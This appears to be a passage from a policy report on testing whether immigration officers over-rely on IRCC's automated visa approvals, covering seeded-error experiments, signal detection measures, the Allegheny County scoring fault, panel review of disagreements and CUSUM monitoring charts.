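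An overall override rate can hide **variation between officers**. In Poland, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. If each had handled 234 profiles, the average caseload, and changed 0.58% of them at random, about 74% would have made at least one change. The real share was much lower, which suggests that some counsellors made many of the changes. Uneven caseloads could account for part of the gap. But AlgorithmWatch also describes large differences between offices. In many, staff in effect left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated its result as one part of a broader assessment.

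Differences like these are informative only if the officers handle similar files, because an officer who gets the difficult cases should override more often. If the agency assigns files at random and one officer changes 5% of outputs while another changes none in a thousand, at least one of them is probably misjudging when to override. A panel can review both sets of files to find out which.

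## Testing for over-reliance directly

An agency can tell whether officers accept wrong approvals only if it knows which approvals are wrong. Override rates, time logs and officers' written reasons don't provide that information. The most direct solution is to deliberately show officers some wrong approvals.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a test file with a known wrong output that the agency places among real files to see whether officers catch the error. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage.

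Suppose an agency prepares 200 files from ineligible applicants and shows them to officers as approved. It gives officers another 200 files, matched for difficulty, without any result. Officers reject 120 of the first set and 160 of the second, so they catch 60% of the errors when they see an approval and 80% when they don't. The 95% interval for the gap is:

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

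With *p*₁ at 60%, *p*₂ at 80% and 200 files in each set, the gap is 20 points, with an interval from about 11 to 29. Seeing the approval almost certainly makes these officers miss errors, and the best estimate is that they miss a quarter of the errors they would otherwise catch.

If the agency waited for real errors instead, officers would have to review 20,000 ordinary files to encounter 200 errors, assuming the software is wrong on 1% of its approvals. They would have to review another 20,000 with the result hidden for comparison. At the visitor-visa pilot's pace of about ten files a day, the first 20,000 would take more than five years. A senior panel would also have to examine every file to calculate a catch rate, because the errors that matter most are the ones officers let through.

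Two hundred files per set is more than enough to detect strong deference. With 80% power, detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% takes about 80 files per set. Detecting a fall to 70% takes about 290, and a fall to 75% about 1,100.

The best comparison is between decisions on the same file. Half the officers see the file with an automated approval, and the other half see it without a result. Each officer gets some files of both kinds but never the same file twice. This cancels out differences in difficulty between files and most differences in strictness between officers.

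Finding realistic errors is harder. Staff who invent errors tend to make them too obvious, so officers will catch nearly all of them. Wrong approvals that were discovered later, for example through a fraud investigation, are more realistic, and a panel can confirm them before the test. They still leave out errors that nobody has noticed, because both officers and the panel miss them.

IRCC tells officers not to reopen eligibility on Tier 1 files, so a seeded test on those files should plant something officers ought to notice while checking admissibility, such as a passport stamp that contradicts the declared travel history. Some officers would see the file with eligibility approved and others with eligibility undecided, and both groups would assess only admissibility. Comparing their results would test the peer reviewers' concern about lenient admissibility checks.

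Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should show evidence that human oversight works and submit that evidence to public review. The results of a seeded test on old files are one of the few kinds of evidence an agency could have before adoption.

### Protecting applicants and staff

A test file must never turn into a real visa. The agency can keep a register of test files outside the processing office and have the case system block the last step for any file on the register. The files also need new names and contact details, to protect the original applicants' privacy and to prevent an officer from ringing a real employer about a test application.

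A less obvious risk to real applicants is that officers who learn they missed planted errors may become suspicious of sound approvals. For some weeks after a test, the agency should watch for a rise in overrides and have a senior officer read every refusal of an automatically approved applicant before it goes out. The test also takes up time that officers could spend on real applications. At ten minutes each, 400 test files take about 67 hours.

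Officers should know that test files exist, but not which files they are or when they will appear. A secret programme would probably leak, and staff would reasonably resent it. The agency should report results by office rather than by name, both for fairness and because one officer's results are too imprecise to use in a performance review. If an officer catches five of ten seeded errors, the 95% Wilson interval for that officer's catch rate runs from 24% to 76%.

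The agency can avoid most of these problems by running the test in a separate session with copies of closed files. Officers will know they are being tested and will read more carefully than usual, so the catch rates will be higher than in live work. A separate session still seems a sensible first step for an agency that has never seeded errors, as long as nobody quotes the results as the live catch rate.

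### Telling skill from suspicion

An officer who rejects every approval will catch every seeded error. The test also needs correct approvals, again shown with and without the automated result, to distinguish such an officer from a skilled one. The agency can then calculate two rates for each condition: *H*, the share of wrong approvals that officers reject, and *F*, the share of correct approvals that they reject.

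Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, turns these into a measure of skill and a measure of leaning:

- sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- bias = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. Sensitivity is zero for an officer who can't tell wrong approvals from correct ones, and rises as the officer gets better at telling them apart. Bias is positive if the officer leans towards accepting and negative if the officer leans towards rejecting.

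| Invented test result | Wrong approvals rejected | Correct approvals rejected | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No result shown | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Approval shown, office 1 | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Approval shown, office 2 | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Approval shown, office 3 | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

Offices 1 and 2 miss the same number of errors. Officers in office 1 can tell good files from bad as well as they could without the automated result, but they give applicants the system approved more benefit of the doubt. Officers in office 2 have become worse at telling good files from bad, probably because they read less. Asking officers to apply a stricter standard could therefore help in office 1, but in office 2 it would mostly produce more wrong refusals.

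Office 3 catches by far the most errors, but its officers are no better than office 2's at telling wrong approvals from correct ones. They catch more because they are more suspicious, and they also turn down 40% of eligible applicants. A manager who looked only at the catch rate would think the other offices should copy office 3.

Plain rates are easier to follow in a public report. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong outputs that officers reject, and the correct reliance rate is the share of correct outputs that they accept. An agency has to publish both, because an officer can score 100% on either one by always giving the same answer.

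Some research still doesn't test for over-reliance directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agree with the AI's recommendations. On that measure, a participant who carefully checks a correct recommendation and accepts it looks more biased than one who rejects it for no reason.

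### Why officers miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In laboratory search tasks, they miss a far larger share of targets when one image in a hundred contains a target than when half the images do.

Part of the explanation is that wrong approvals are rare. If officers caught 80% of wrong approvals and rejected 10% of correct ones, then in 10,000 approvals with a 1% error rate they would catch 80 errors and wrongly reject 990 eligible people. No office would tolerate that for long, so officers learn to demand stronger evidence before rejecting an approval.

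Signal detection theory shows how large this effect can be. Let *q* be the share of approvals that are wrong. To make as few mistakes as possible, an officer should reject a file only if its evidence is at least (1 − *q*)/*q* times as likely to come from a wrong approval as from a correct one. That ratio is 1 when half the approvals are wrong and 99 when 1% are. With a sensitivity of 2.12, and assuming normal distributions with equal variance, the officer would catch about 86% of the errors in the first case and about 14% in the second. If the agency considers a wrong approval ten times as serious as a wrong rejection, the 14% rises to about half.

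So an officer can miss most rare errors without being lazy or trusting the software too much, though laziness may still contribute. Someone who hasn't found a problem in weeks will tend to stop looking sooner, and an officer who lets a wrong approval through usually never hears about it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a systematic review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An agency that improves its software should therefore expect officers to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

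This also limits what a seeded test can show. If half the files in a test session are wrong, officers will soon notice and catch more errors than they do in ordinary work. Spreading the errors out only partly solves this problem. If the agency mixes its 200 seeded errors into 20,000 ordinary approvals that already contain 200 real ones, it still doubles the error rate. The difference in catch rates between the two conditions should be more trustworthy than either rate alone, because officers meet errors equally often in both.

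An agency that keeps seeding a few errors, and tells officers afterwards which ones they missed, also gives them the practice and feedback they lose when the software rarely makes mistakes.

### Hiding the result at random

The agency can also use unaltered real files and randomly assign whether the officer sees the software's finding. In a large enough sample, the two groups of files will be alike, so the agency doesn't have to match files or invent errors.

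This test is difficult because it needs many files. If officers reject 0.8% of approvals when the result is hidden and 0.4% when they can see it, the agency needs about 5,800 files in each group to have 80% power to detect the difference. With seeded errors, the same deference would lower the catch rate from 80% to 40%, and fewer than 30 files per group would be enough to detect it.

The panel, however, needs to judge only the files that officers rejected, about 46 in one group and 23 in the other. If the second group has fewer *correct* rejections, the difference is an estimate of the errors that officers let through after seeing the approval.

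Whether an experiment randomises files or officers can affect its estimate of the algorithm's effect. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) models a decision-maker who becomes more likely to agree with an algorithm each time they use it. If the algorithm is better than guessing, an experiment that randomises case by case underestimates its effect, and the error grows as the experiment runs longer. An officer who sees the result on half of 1,000 files has 500 occasions to get used to it, compared with 1,000 in normal use.

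Officers will look more independent in the experiment than they will be after a year of ordinary use, so an agency worried about deference will underestimate it. Randomising officers instead, so that some always see the automated result and others never do, avoids this problem. It requires many officers, because one unusually strict person can distort a small group's average.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) describe a trial of this general kind in child protection, with 4,681 observations. They gave real-time access to an algorithm to workers who decide which reports to investigate, and compared the results with those of workers without it. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. Workers with access shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, without mechanically following the algorithm.

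The trial's strength is that it uses hospital admissions as an outcome, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the decision. But it shows only the tool's overall effect, so it wouldn't reveal whether workers who do better on average with an algorithm still accept some of its mistakes. Trials like this are also scarce. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) calls field experiments on decision systems "a nascent effort" and finds few of high quality.

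### Asking for a provisional finding first

In a variant of this design, the officer records a provisional finding before seeing the software's result and may revise the finding afterward. This lets the agency compare the officer's findings before and after on the same file. It can count how often officers abandon a correct rejection after seeing a wrong approval, and how often they reverse a mistaken rejection after seeing a correct approval.

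It can then use stricter versions of the two reliance rates. These leave out files on which the officer and the software agreed from the start, because the officer didn't have to choose between two answers. Suppose officers provisionally reject 80 applications that the software wrongly approved and stick to 60 of those rejections. If they also provisionally reject 40 that it correctly approved but change their minds on 30, both rates are 75%.

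People tend to defend an answer they have already written down, so this design probably understates how much officers defer when the approval is on the screen from the beginning. For the same reason, some agencies might want to use it as a permanent safeguard. Using it on every file would defeat the purpose of IRCC's tool, since each file would need a full eligibility review, but it is feasible on a sample.

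### A fault in Allegheny County

Nobody could ethically show child-protection staff false scores on real children to see what happens. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, it happened by accident.

In August 2016 the county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 to help hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong inputs, many of them zeros, so staff had seen wrong scores on some calls. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017.

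Staff investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked in error. They also noticed when scores were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because more than half of the underscored families they investigated later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

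This is the best evidence that experienced staff can disregard a wrong output in real work. It doesn't show how much they over-relied on the score, because they still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families, and there is no way to know how many of those they would have investigated without the flag. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, so a family wrongly scored 18 may still have given a worker good reason for concern.

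The conditions were also favourable. Staff heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. They had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired afterwards would do as well. The same question will arise at any visa office where new officers have never assessed a routine file on their own.

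Agencies can prepare to learn from faults in their own systems by keeping both the output that staff saw and the data needed to recalculate it. Allegheny's fault was informative only because records of both survived. An agency that overwrites a wrong output when it fixes a bug loses a test of over-reliance that it did not have to set up.

### Caseworkers, cadets and civil servants

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a seeded-error test with people who do this kind of work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits, and gave each 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 answered without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could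 set the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of questions correctly. Accuracy was 27 points higher with the best chatbots (at least 96% accurate) and 8 points higher with the worst group (53% to 73% accurate). But on easy questions, those that caseworkers without a chatbot did best on, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Most of the people who would have answered these correctly went along with the mistake.

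The same caseworkers also relied on the chatbot too little. On hard questions they scored 22% alone and 65% when every suggestion was correct, although copying the suggestions would have scored 100%. Over-reliance and under-reliance can evidently occur in the same office, and an average agreement rate would not separate them.

These caseworkers help applicants and don't decide eligibility. They also cover many programmes, and said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. An eligibility officer who handles one programme should know the rules better and need less advice. More than a third of participants failed an attention check, which the researchers defend as realistic.

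Such experiments also can't show whether people keep using the tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises an evaluation, apparently of the same chatbot project, that added a 14-week pilot to the randomised trial. Use of the chatbot tended to decline. A visa officer can't choose to stop using the software, because its approval arrives with the file.

Kahn and her co-authors compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

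Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. The gap is large either way, but its cause is less certain. Cadets receive training in AI and in making high-stakes decisions, but they were also better at the task to begin with (77% correct in practice, against 52% for the public) and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

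Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure looks inflated. The 516 cadet trials in the analysis are almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, so the figure probably counts as rejections many cases in which cadets kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

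Experiments with Dutch participants found no automation bias. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and the researchers varied whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. People followed the algorithm no more than the expert. This need not contradict the earlier findings, because the comparison is narrower than asking whether people follow bad advice. Someone who defers equally to software and to colleagues shows no automation bias on this definition, but still lets errors through. The cadets showed a similar pattern, switching about as often for an AI as for a human analyst.

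More worryingly for an agency, participants in the second Dutch experiment were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A later round with civil servants did not show this pattern, but it took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm, when officials were probably on their guard. An agency can check for this bias by preparing versions of seeded files that differ only in the applicant's nationality and comparing the results for each version. An office-wide average won't show whether officers overturn correct approvals more often for one nationality.

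### How far the laboratory results carry over

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The numbers are approximate because the review's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten. Most of the studies that found the bias used online crowd workers with no stake in the task, or experts on a task outside their job. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks similar to their own work. According to the review, this is because crowd workers are paid to finish quickly and have no reason to check.

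That fits Allegheny County but not Los Angeles, where real caseworkers answering realistic questions often abandoned correct answers. People may resist bad advice when they have independent evidence and are confident in their own judgment, which would explain the difference. The Allegheny hotline staff had the caller's account and the family's records. The Los Angeles caseworkers had a question on a screen, were told not to look anything up, and were right only half the time without advice.

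A visa officer is somewhere in between. The officer knows the programme well and can open the whole file, but has little time and perhaps no reason to do so. Laboratory tests also include far more wrong advice than visa work does. The AI advice to cadets was wrong about half the time, and the worst chatbot was wrong on 21 of 45 questions. Officers who see one wrong approval in a hundred will probably be less alert than either group. The percentages from these studies therefore can't be used as estimates for an eligibility tool, and an agency has to measure its own.

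### Whether officers treat unapproved applicants more harshly

Seeded errors involve applicants the software approved. The opposite risk is that officers start refusing more of the applicants it did not approve, which IRCC acknowledged in its reply to the peer review. Raw refusal rates can't show whether this is happening, because the tool removes the easy cases.

A before-and-after comparison can correct for that if the agency runs the current rules on applications from before the launch. The agency can then identify the applicants the tool would have left to officers and compare them with those it leaves to officers now. If officers refused 30% of 5,000 such applicants before the launch and 34% of 5,000 afterwards, the refusal rate rose by 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 6.

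Other things may also have changed, such as the economy or the department's instructions, so the agency needs a comparison group that the launch did not affect. If refusals rose by 3 points in that group over the same period, only 1 of the 4 points can be attributed to the tool. IRCC had a natural comparison group when it launched the visitor-visa models for China and India in 2018, because other countries had no model until January 2022. The pandemic makes the later years hard to use, but 2018 and 2019 should be usable.

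The Allegheny data show why it's worth separating the groups. Before the tool arrived, staff investigated 58% of the calls it would have marked mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The rate for low- and moderate-risk calls fell, and the overall share stayed at about 45% because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for. Anyone who looked only at the total would have missed both changes. At a visa office, where the tool approves applicants instead of flagging families, the applicants it doesn't approve might receive more scrutiny.

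Another test is to compare files just either side of an approval threshold. For example, a rule might approve returning visitors whose last visa was less than ten years ago, provided they meet other conditions. Applicants at nine years and eleven months are much the same as applicants at ten years and one month, but only the first group gets an automatic approval. If officers treat the two groups very differently, the automatic approval is probably the reason.

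Admissibility is a better outcome for the agency to compare than eligibility refusals, because officers check it on both sides of the threshold. Eligibility refusals will always jump at the threshold, since officers examine eligibility on only one side. If officers find 2% of 5,000 applicants inadmissible just outside the ten years and 1.2% of 5,000 just inside, the gap is 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.3. That would suggest officers screen approved applicants less thoroughly, although part of the gap may again come from how much of the file they read.

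The agency can use the same rule to look for harshness by comparing eligibility refusals just outside the ten years with those for similar applicants before the launch. This gives little evidence about applicants far from the threshold. It also requires a rule with a numerical threshold, and a decision tree may have few of those. The agency should also check that nothing else changes at ten years, such as how long it keeps old records.

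A randomised test would be cleaner than either comparison. The agency takes applications that the tool did not approve, tells officers the result for a randomly chosen half, and withholds it for the other half. The second half has to be mixed with many approved applications whose results are also withheld, or officers will guess what a withheld result means. If officers refuse 34% of applicants when they know the tool did not approve them and 30% when they don't know, seeing the result is making them more likely to refuse, and the agency can stop displaying it.

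## Settling disagreements and acting on them

When an officer rejects an application that the software approved, the disagreement alone doesn't show which was right. The agency needs a reference decision, which is a finding by a senior reviewer or panel that the agency treats as correct when assessing the officer and the software. It also has to work out why they differed, because a badly written rule and a tired officer need different remedies.

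### How the panel decides

The panel should see neither finding before it decides. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe the same precaution in an update to a model that predicts delirium in intensive care. Identifying delirium requires some judgment, so the assessors did not see the model's predictions.

Besides hiding the officer's and the software's findings from the panel, the agency should mix in plenty of files on which the two agreed. Otherwise, the panel will know that an officer rejected the software's finding in every file it receives.

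Two panel members then read each file as it stood on the day the software approved it, and separately record a finding. They should be able to answer that either finding would be reasonable, because otherwise the panel would have to call one side wrong in cases with no single right answer. The agency waits until both have answered before showing them the rule that approved the file, the officer's reasons and anything that arrived later. They need all of this to say what caused the disagreement.

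### Sorting 28 disagreements

In the illustrative sample of 5,500 visitor-visa files, officers disagreed with 28 approvals. The panel might sort them like this:

| Cause | Files | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty rule | 9 | The rule counts any visa from the past ten years as good travel history, even one the agency later cancelled | Suspend and rewrite the rule, then search past approvals |
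| Bad data | 4 | An earlier refusal sits under an old passport number, so the software missed it | Repair the record matching and rerun affected files |
| Officer error | 7 | The officer overlooked the second page of a bank statement | Approve the applicant and tell the officer |
| New information | 3 | An employer wrote after the automated approval to say the applicant had lost the job | Ask the applicant about it and leave the rule alone |
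| Legitimate discretion | 5 | A retired applicant has modest savings and a daughter in Toronto who will pay | Accept either finding, and clarify the policy if such cases are common |

Some cases will seem to fit two causes. If the rule would have given the right answer with correct data, the cause is incorrect data. If the officer would have approved the file on the day the software did, the cause is new information.

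The software was wrong on 13 files, the officers were wrong on seven, and neither was wrong on the other eight. So the software's known error rate is about 0.24%, roughly half the disagreement rate. That suggests officers would have caught about 117 wrong approvals among the 49,500 that nobody reviewed, with a 95% interval from roughly 70 to 200.

The seven officer errors are a reason to settle disputes before any refusal goes out, because these applicants were eligible.

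The eight files on which nobody erred are a reason not to aim for 100% agreement. An agency could reach that level only if officers gave up their discretion or ignored late evidence.

### Errors that officer and software share

The agreed files in the panel's pile also help find errors that both the officer and the software made. Suppose the panel reads 300 of the 5,472 agreed files, chosen at random, and finds three wrong approvals. That is 1%, which implies about 55 across all the agreed files, four times the 13 found through disagreements. The 95% interval is wide, from about 19 to 159, but even the low end exceeds 13. On the central estimate, officers working blind caught only about one wrong approval in five.

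If the panel found no errors in the 300 files, there could still be up to 55 in the full set they were sampled from, by the rule of three. Reading all 328 files twice, at 15 minutes per reading, would take about 160 hours, so few agencies will want to read many more.

A panel of senior officers may also have the same blind spots as everyone else, so it should check some documents at the source, for example by calling the employer named in a letter. IRCC does this for study permits by asking schools to confirm their letters of acceptance. The Auditor General of Canada reports in *International Student Program reforms controlled growth, fell short on improving integrity* that the system flagged 12,131 of about 841,000 letters, or 1.4%, for potential fraud. Schools had cancelled another 1.0%. An officer who only read the letters could easily have missed many of these.

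### What a 99% target permits

A 99% agreement target can be met even if officers dispute 550 of 55,000 approvals. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the mistakes are and how well the software should perform.

A 99% agreement target is far too loose for some programmes. Before launching the International Experience Canada model, IRCC ran the model's criteria over closed applications from 2019 and 2022, according to its *Gender-Based Analysis Plus*. Officers had refused none of the 37,197 applications from 2019 that the model would have approved, and five of the 34,232 from 2022. A 99% target would still have been met with up to 342 refusals in the 2022 group.

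If IRCC reviewed a tenth of those approvals and officers still rejected them at the 2022 rate, it would expect one disagreement every two years. Three in a single year would happen by chance only about one time in 70, so they would be worth investigating, even though a 99% agreement target would allow 34 a year.

IRCC didn't use the old files to develop the model, so it considers the test unbiased. That rules out criteria made to fit those files. But officers wrote the criteria, so the test can't reveal mistakes that officers habitually make.

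It is better to set the target from a model's own baseline and to give each rule its own alarm level, since the overall rate can hide a bad rule.

### Charts that update with every file

A quarterly or annual average can hide a recent decline behind earlier good months. German regulators compare hospitals' annual results with national targets, and Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) say in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* that up to a year and a half can pass between an event and a response.

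A control chart plots results as they come in and raises an alarm when they cross a limit. The simplest kind plots each week's disagreement rate, with limits three standard errors either side of the usual rate. It works badly here because, with 70 files a week and a usual rate of 0.5%, about 70% of weeks have no disagreements and the lower limit is below zero. SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* (2008) warns that the standard limits aren't valid for samples this small.

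A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, suits rare events better. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* traces it to a statistician named Page, who described it in 1954. The chart starts at zero and changes with every file:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ)

The weight *W*ₜ depends on the usual disagreement rate, *c*₀, and the rate the agency wants to detect, *c*₁:

- if officer and software disagree, *W*ₜ = ln(*c*₁/*c*₀)
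- if they agree, *W*ₜ = ln((1 − *c*₁)/(1 − *c*₀))

A chart set up to detect a rise in the disagreement rate from 0.5% to 1% adds 0.693 to a running total for each disagreement and subtracts 0.005 for each agreement, so it takes about 138 agreements to cancel one disagreement. At the usual rate, disagreements come about every 200 files and the total keeps falling back to zero, but at 1% they come about every 100 files and the total climbs.

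No simple formula gives the alarm limit. Hubig and colleagues suggest simulating many runs at the usual rate, recording the highest point of each, and choosing a limit that only a small share of those points exceed.

The table compares a CUSUM with an alarm limit of 2.77 and a quarterly review that raises an alarm at eight disagreements in 900 files. At ten files a day, both raise about one false alarm every three years. The figures are approximate averages for a change that begins on the first day of a quarter.

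| True disagreement rate | Files until CUSUM alarm | Files until quarterly alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (no change) | 10,600 | 10,500 |
| 1% | 1,070 | 1,330 |
| 3% | 180 | 900 |

If the disagreement rate doubles, the CUSUM chart detects the change a little under a month sooner than the quarterly review. If a miscoded rule pushes disagreement to 3%, the chart signals in under three weeks, whereas the quarterly review happens only at the end of the quarter.

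Charts work poorly when there are few files. In simulations by Hubig and colleagues, most charts for hospitals with about seven relevant cases a year raised no alarm within the year, even when results had deteriorated. A chart for a rule with only a few dozen sampled files a year has the same problem, so the agency should investigate each disagreement under that rule instead.

The agency can also chart the share of applications that the software approves, which requires no work from officers. Nalbandian says IRCC counts daily how many visitor-visa applications go to each tier. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of medical imaging software, uses CUSUM charts to detect a doubling or halving in the odds of a positive output. The baseline has to come from similar files. Under IRCC's working-holiday criteria, the approval rate was 46% and 48% for closed applications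 from 2019 and 2022, but only about a third for the open applications it tested in 2023, perhaps because officers had already cleared many of the easy ones.

### Suspending rules and reopening approvals

An alarm may result from chance, a change in who applies or a fault in the software. Feng and colleagues recommend looking for the cause before deciding on a correction. Someone must also have the authority to switch the software off. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* calls for named owners and "stop rules", without which a model can stay in use while its performance declines unnoticed.

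The agency should be quick to suspend an eligibility rule, because suspension does little harm: the affected applications go to officers and take longer. One confirmed fault in a rule's logic is enough reason, since the software will repeat the mistake on every matching file. After a chart alarm, it makes sense to suspend the rule until the panel has read the disputed files. A single officer's rejection of an automated assessment is not enough, because the panel may overturn that rejection.

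An agency needs stronger grounds to reopen past approvals, because the people affected may already have booked flights or moved. Readable rules make it easier to find the affected cases. Suppose the faulty travel-history rule approved 6,000 applicants, and 140 of them had a cancelled visa. The agency can look up those 140 and leave the other 5,860 alone. Some of the 140 will have been eligible anyway, and some will have visited and gone home on time. The rest should have a chance to respond before the agency cancels their approvals.

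An agency also has to act on what it finds. The Auditor General of Canada reports that IRCC issued 800 study permits between 2018 and 2023 to people it later found had used fraudulent documents or misrepresented information, and that it did not follow up. Of these people, 625 applied for permanent residence or another temporary permit, and IRCC approved 456 of them. Officers presumably made the original decisions, since IRCC lists no tool that approves first study permits, but an automated approval would raise the same problem. The agency also has to add the later finding to the data that the software reads, or the mistaken approval may count in the applicant's favour next time.

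The audit also recommends that IRCC adjust its risk assessment for permit extensions where the applicant first came through the Student Direct Stream. The government cancelled this faster route because of what the border agency, the CBSA (2026), calls a high rate of fraudulent activity. IRCC's study permit extension model should also take this into account.

### The plan for working-holiday permits

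IRCC's response to the peer review of the International Experience Canada model is a rare public outline of such a follow-up plan. Besides the twice-weekly random sample, IRCC said its Advanced Analytics Solutions Centre would produce weekly statistics. If these suggest possible abuse of the programme, the plan provides for targeted integrity reviews. The Integrity Risk Management Branch then proposes remedies to the programme's owners.

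The plan rightly names a branch, but the escalation route deals with abuse by applicants. The published summary describes no equivalent for a faulty rule or for officers who have stopped checking, although over-reliance was one of the peer reviewers' two main concerns. The weekly statistics serve another purpose, ensuring that applicants have "equitable access" to the programme. The branch only proposes remedies, and the summary doesn't say who can suspend the model.

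After three months, IRCC may move from weekly to fortnightly or monthly reports if "key performance metrics" meet expectations. The summary doesn't define the metrics or the expectations. It mentions reducing only the frequency of reports, so the twice-weekly sample may continue unchanged.

Reviewing 80 files a week at ten minutes each takes staff about 13 hours, while updating a chart by computer takes almost no staff time. Reporting less often therefore saves little beyond meeting time. At the 2022 volume, the model would approve about 660 applicants a week, so waiting three more weeks for a report could let a fault affect another 2,000 approvals.

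Reviewing fewer files saves time that staff could use for harder cases, but it also slows detection. With half as many files, a chart takes about twice as long to show the same change. Officers would also get less practice at assessing eligibility in full.

A three-month trial is also short, producing only 1,040 reviews at 80 files a week. Even if officers agreed with every approval, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 0.29%, about 20 times the rate in the 2022 test. The programme runs in annual seasons, so applicants in the first three months may not resemble those who apply later.

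Good results can also lead an agency to automate more. Officers approved 81% of the applications that the model would have left to them in 2019 and 87% in 2022, and IRCC suggests that a future version could approve some of these automatically. That seems reasonable for groups whom officers almost never refuse. But IRCC should return to full checks whenever it widens the rules, because the earlier results don't cover the newly approved applicants.

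### What happens after the decision

If a visitor later overstays, the approval may have been wrong, though visitors' plans can also change for honest reasons. Evidence of overstaying arrives late, so Feng and colleagues suggest tracking an earlier outcome that tends to correlate with the one of interest. For students, this could be whether they enrol in their first term.

IRCC's student programme shows how hard follow-up can be. The Auditor General of Canada reports that the department flagged 153,324 students as potentially breaking their permit conditions in 2023 and 2024, but opened only 4,057 investigations. It completed 3,105 of them, confirming that 1,401 students were studying and 50 were breaking their conditions. The other 1,654 never replied. The non-compliance rate among these 3,105 students is therefore 1.6% if all the students who didn't reply were complying, and 55% if none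 were.

CP24's *Auditor general report finds reforms to international student program fell short* (2026) quotes the audit as saying that IRCC did little to confirm non-compliance beyond contacting the student. An agency that wants to judge its software by outcomes would do better to follow a small random sample of approved applicants thoroughly than to flag 150,000 students and hear back from a few.

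Waiting for people to report problems is an even weaker check. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that clears healthy patients' X-rays without a radiologist, much as an automated system might approve routine visas without an officer. The paper says reports of harm are probably not enough, because people report so few problems with medical devices, and suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared images.

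Appeals and court reversals provide very little evidence about automatic approvals, because applicants challenge refusals and almost never challenge their own approvals. They do provide some evidence about the officers whose decisions serve as the standard. But most refused visitors have little reason to spend money on a Canadian court case, and if they don't challenge the refusal, any mistake in it goes unrecorded.

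A later application can reveal some wrong refusals. IRCC says it approves many clients with earlier refusals. If an applicant is approved soon after a refusal with the same evidence, one of the two decisions was probably wrong, but if the applicant added a missing document, the refusal may have been correct.

If an agency assigns files to officers at random, it can also learn about refused applicants by comparing strict and lenient officers. Suppose strict officers approve 80% of applicants, of whom 2.0% later break the conditions of their stay, and lenient officers approve 85%, of whom 2.2% do. The lenient officers' extra approvals are 5% of all applicants, and the breach rate among them is (0.85 × 2.2% − 0.80 × 2.0%) ÷ 0.05, or 5.4%. So nearly 95% of the applicants whom only a lenient officer would approve kept to their conditions. This assumes that lenient officers approve everyone whom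 strict officers would, and it doesn't cover applicants whom both would refuse.

### Telling officers the results

Nalbandian couldn't establish whether IRCC tells officers the agreement rate. She fears that knowing it would make them more complacent. No experiment seems to have tested this effect, but it would fit the earlier evidence on consistently accurate automation.

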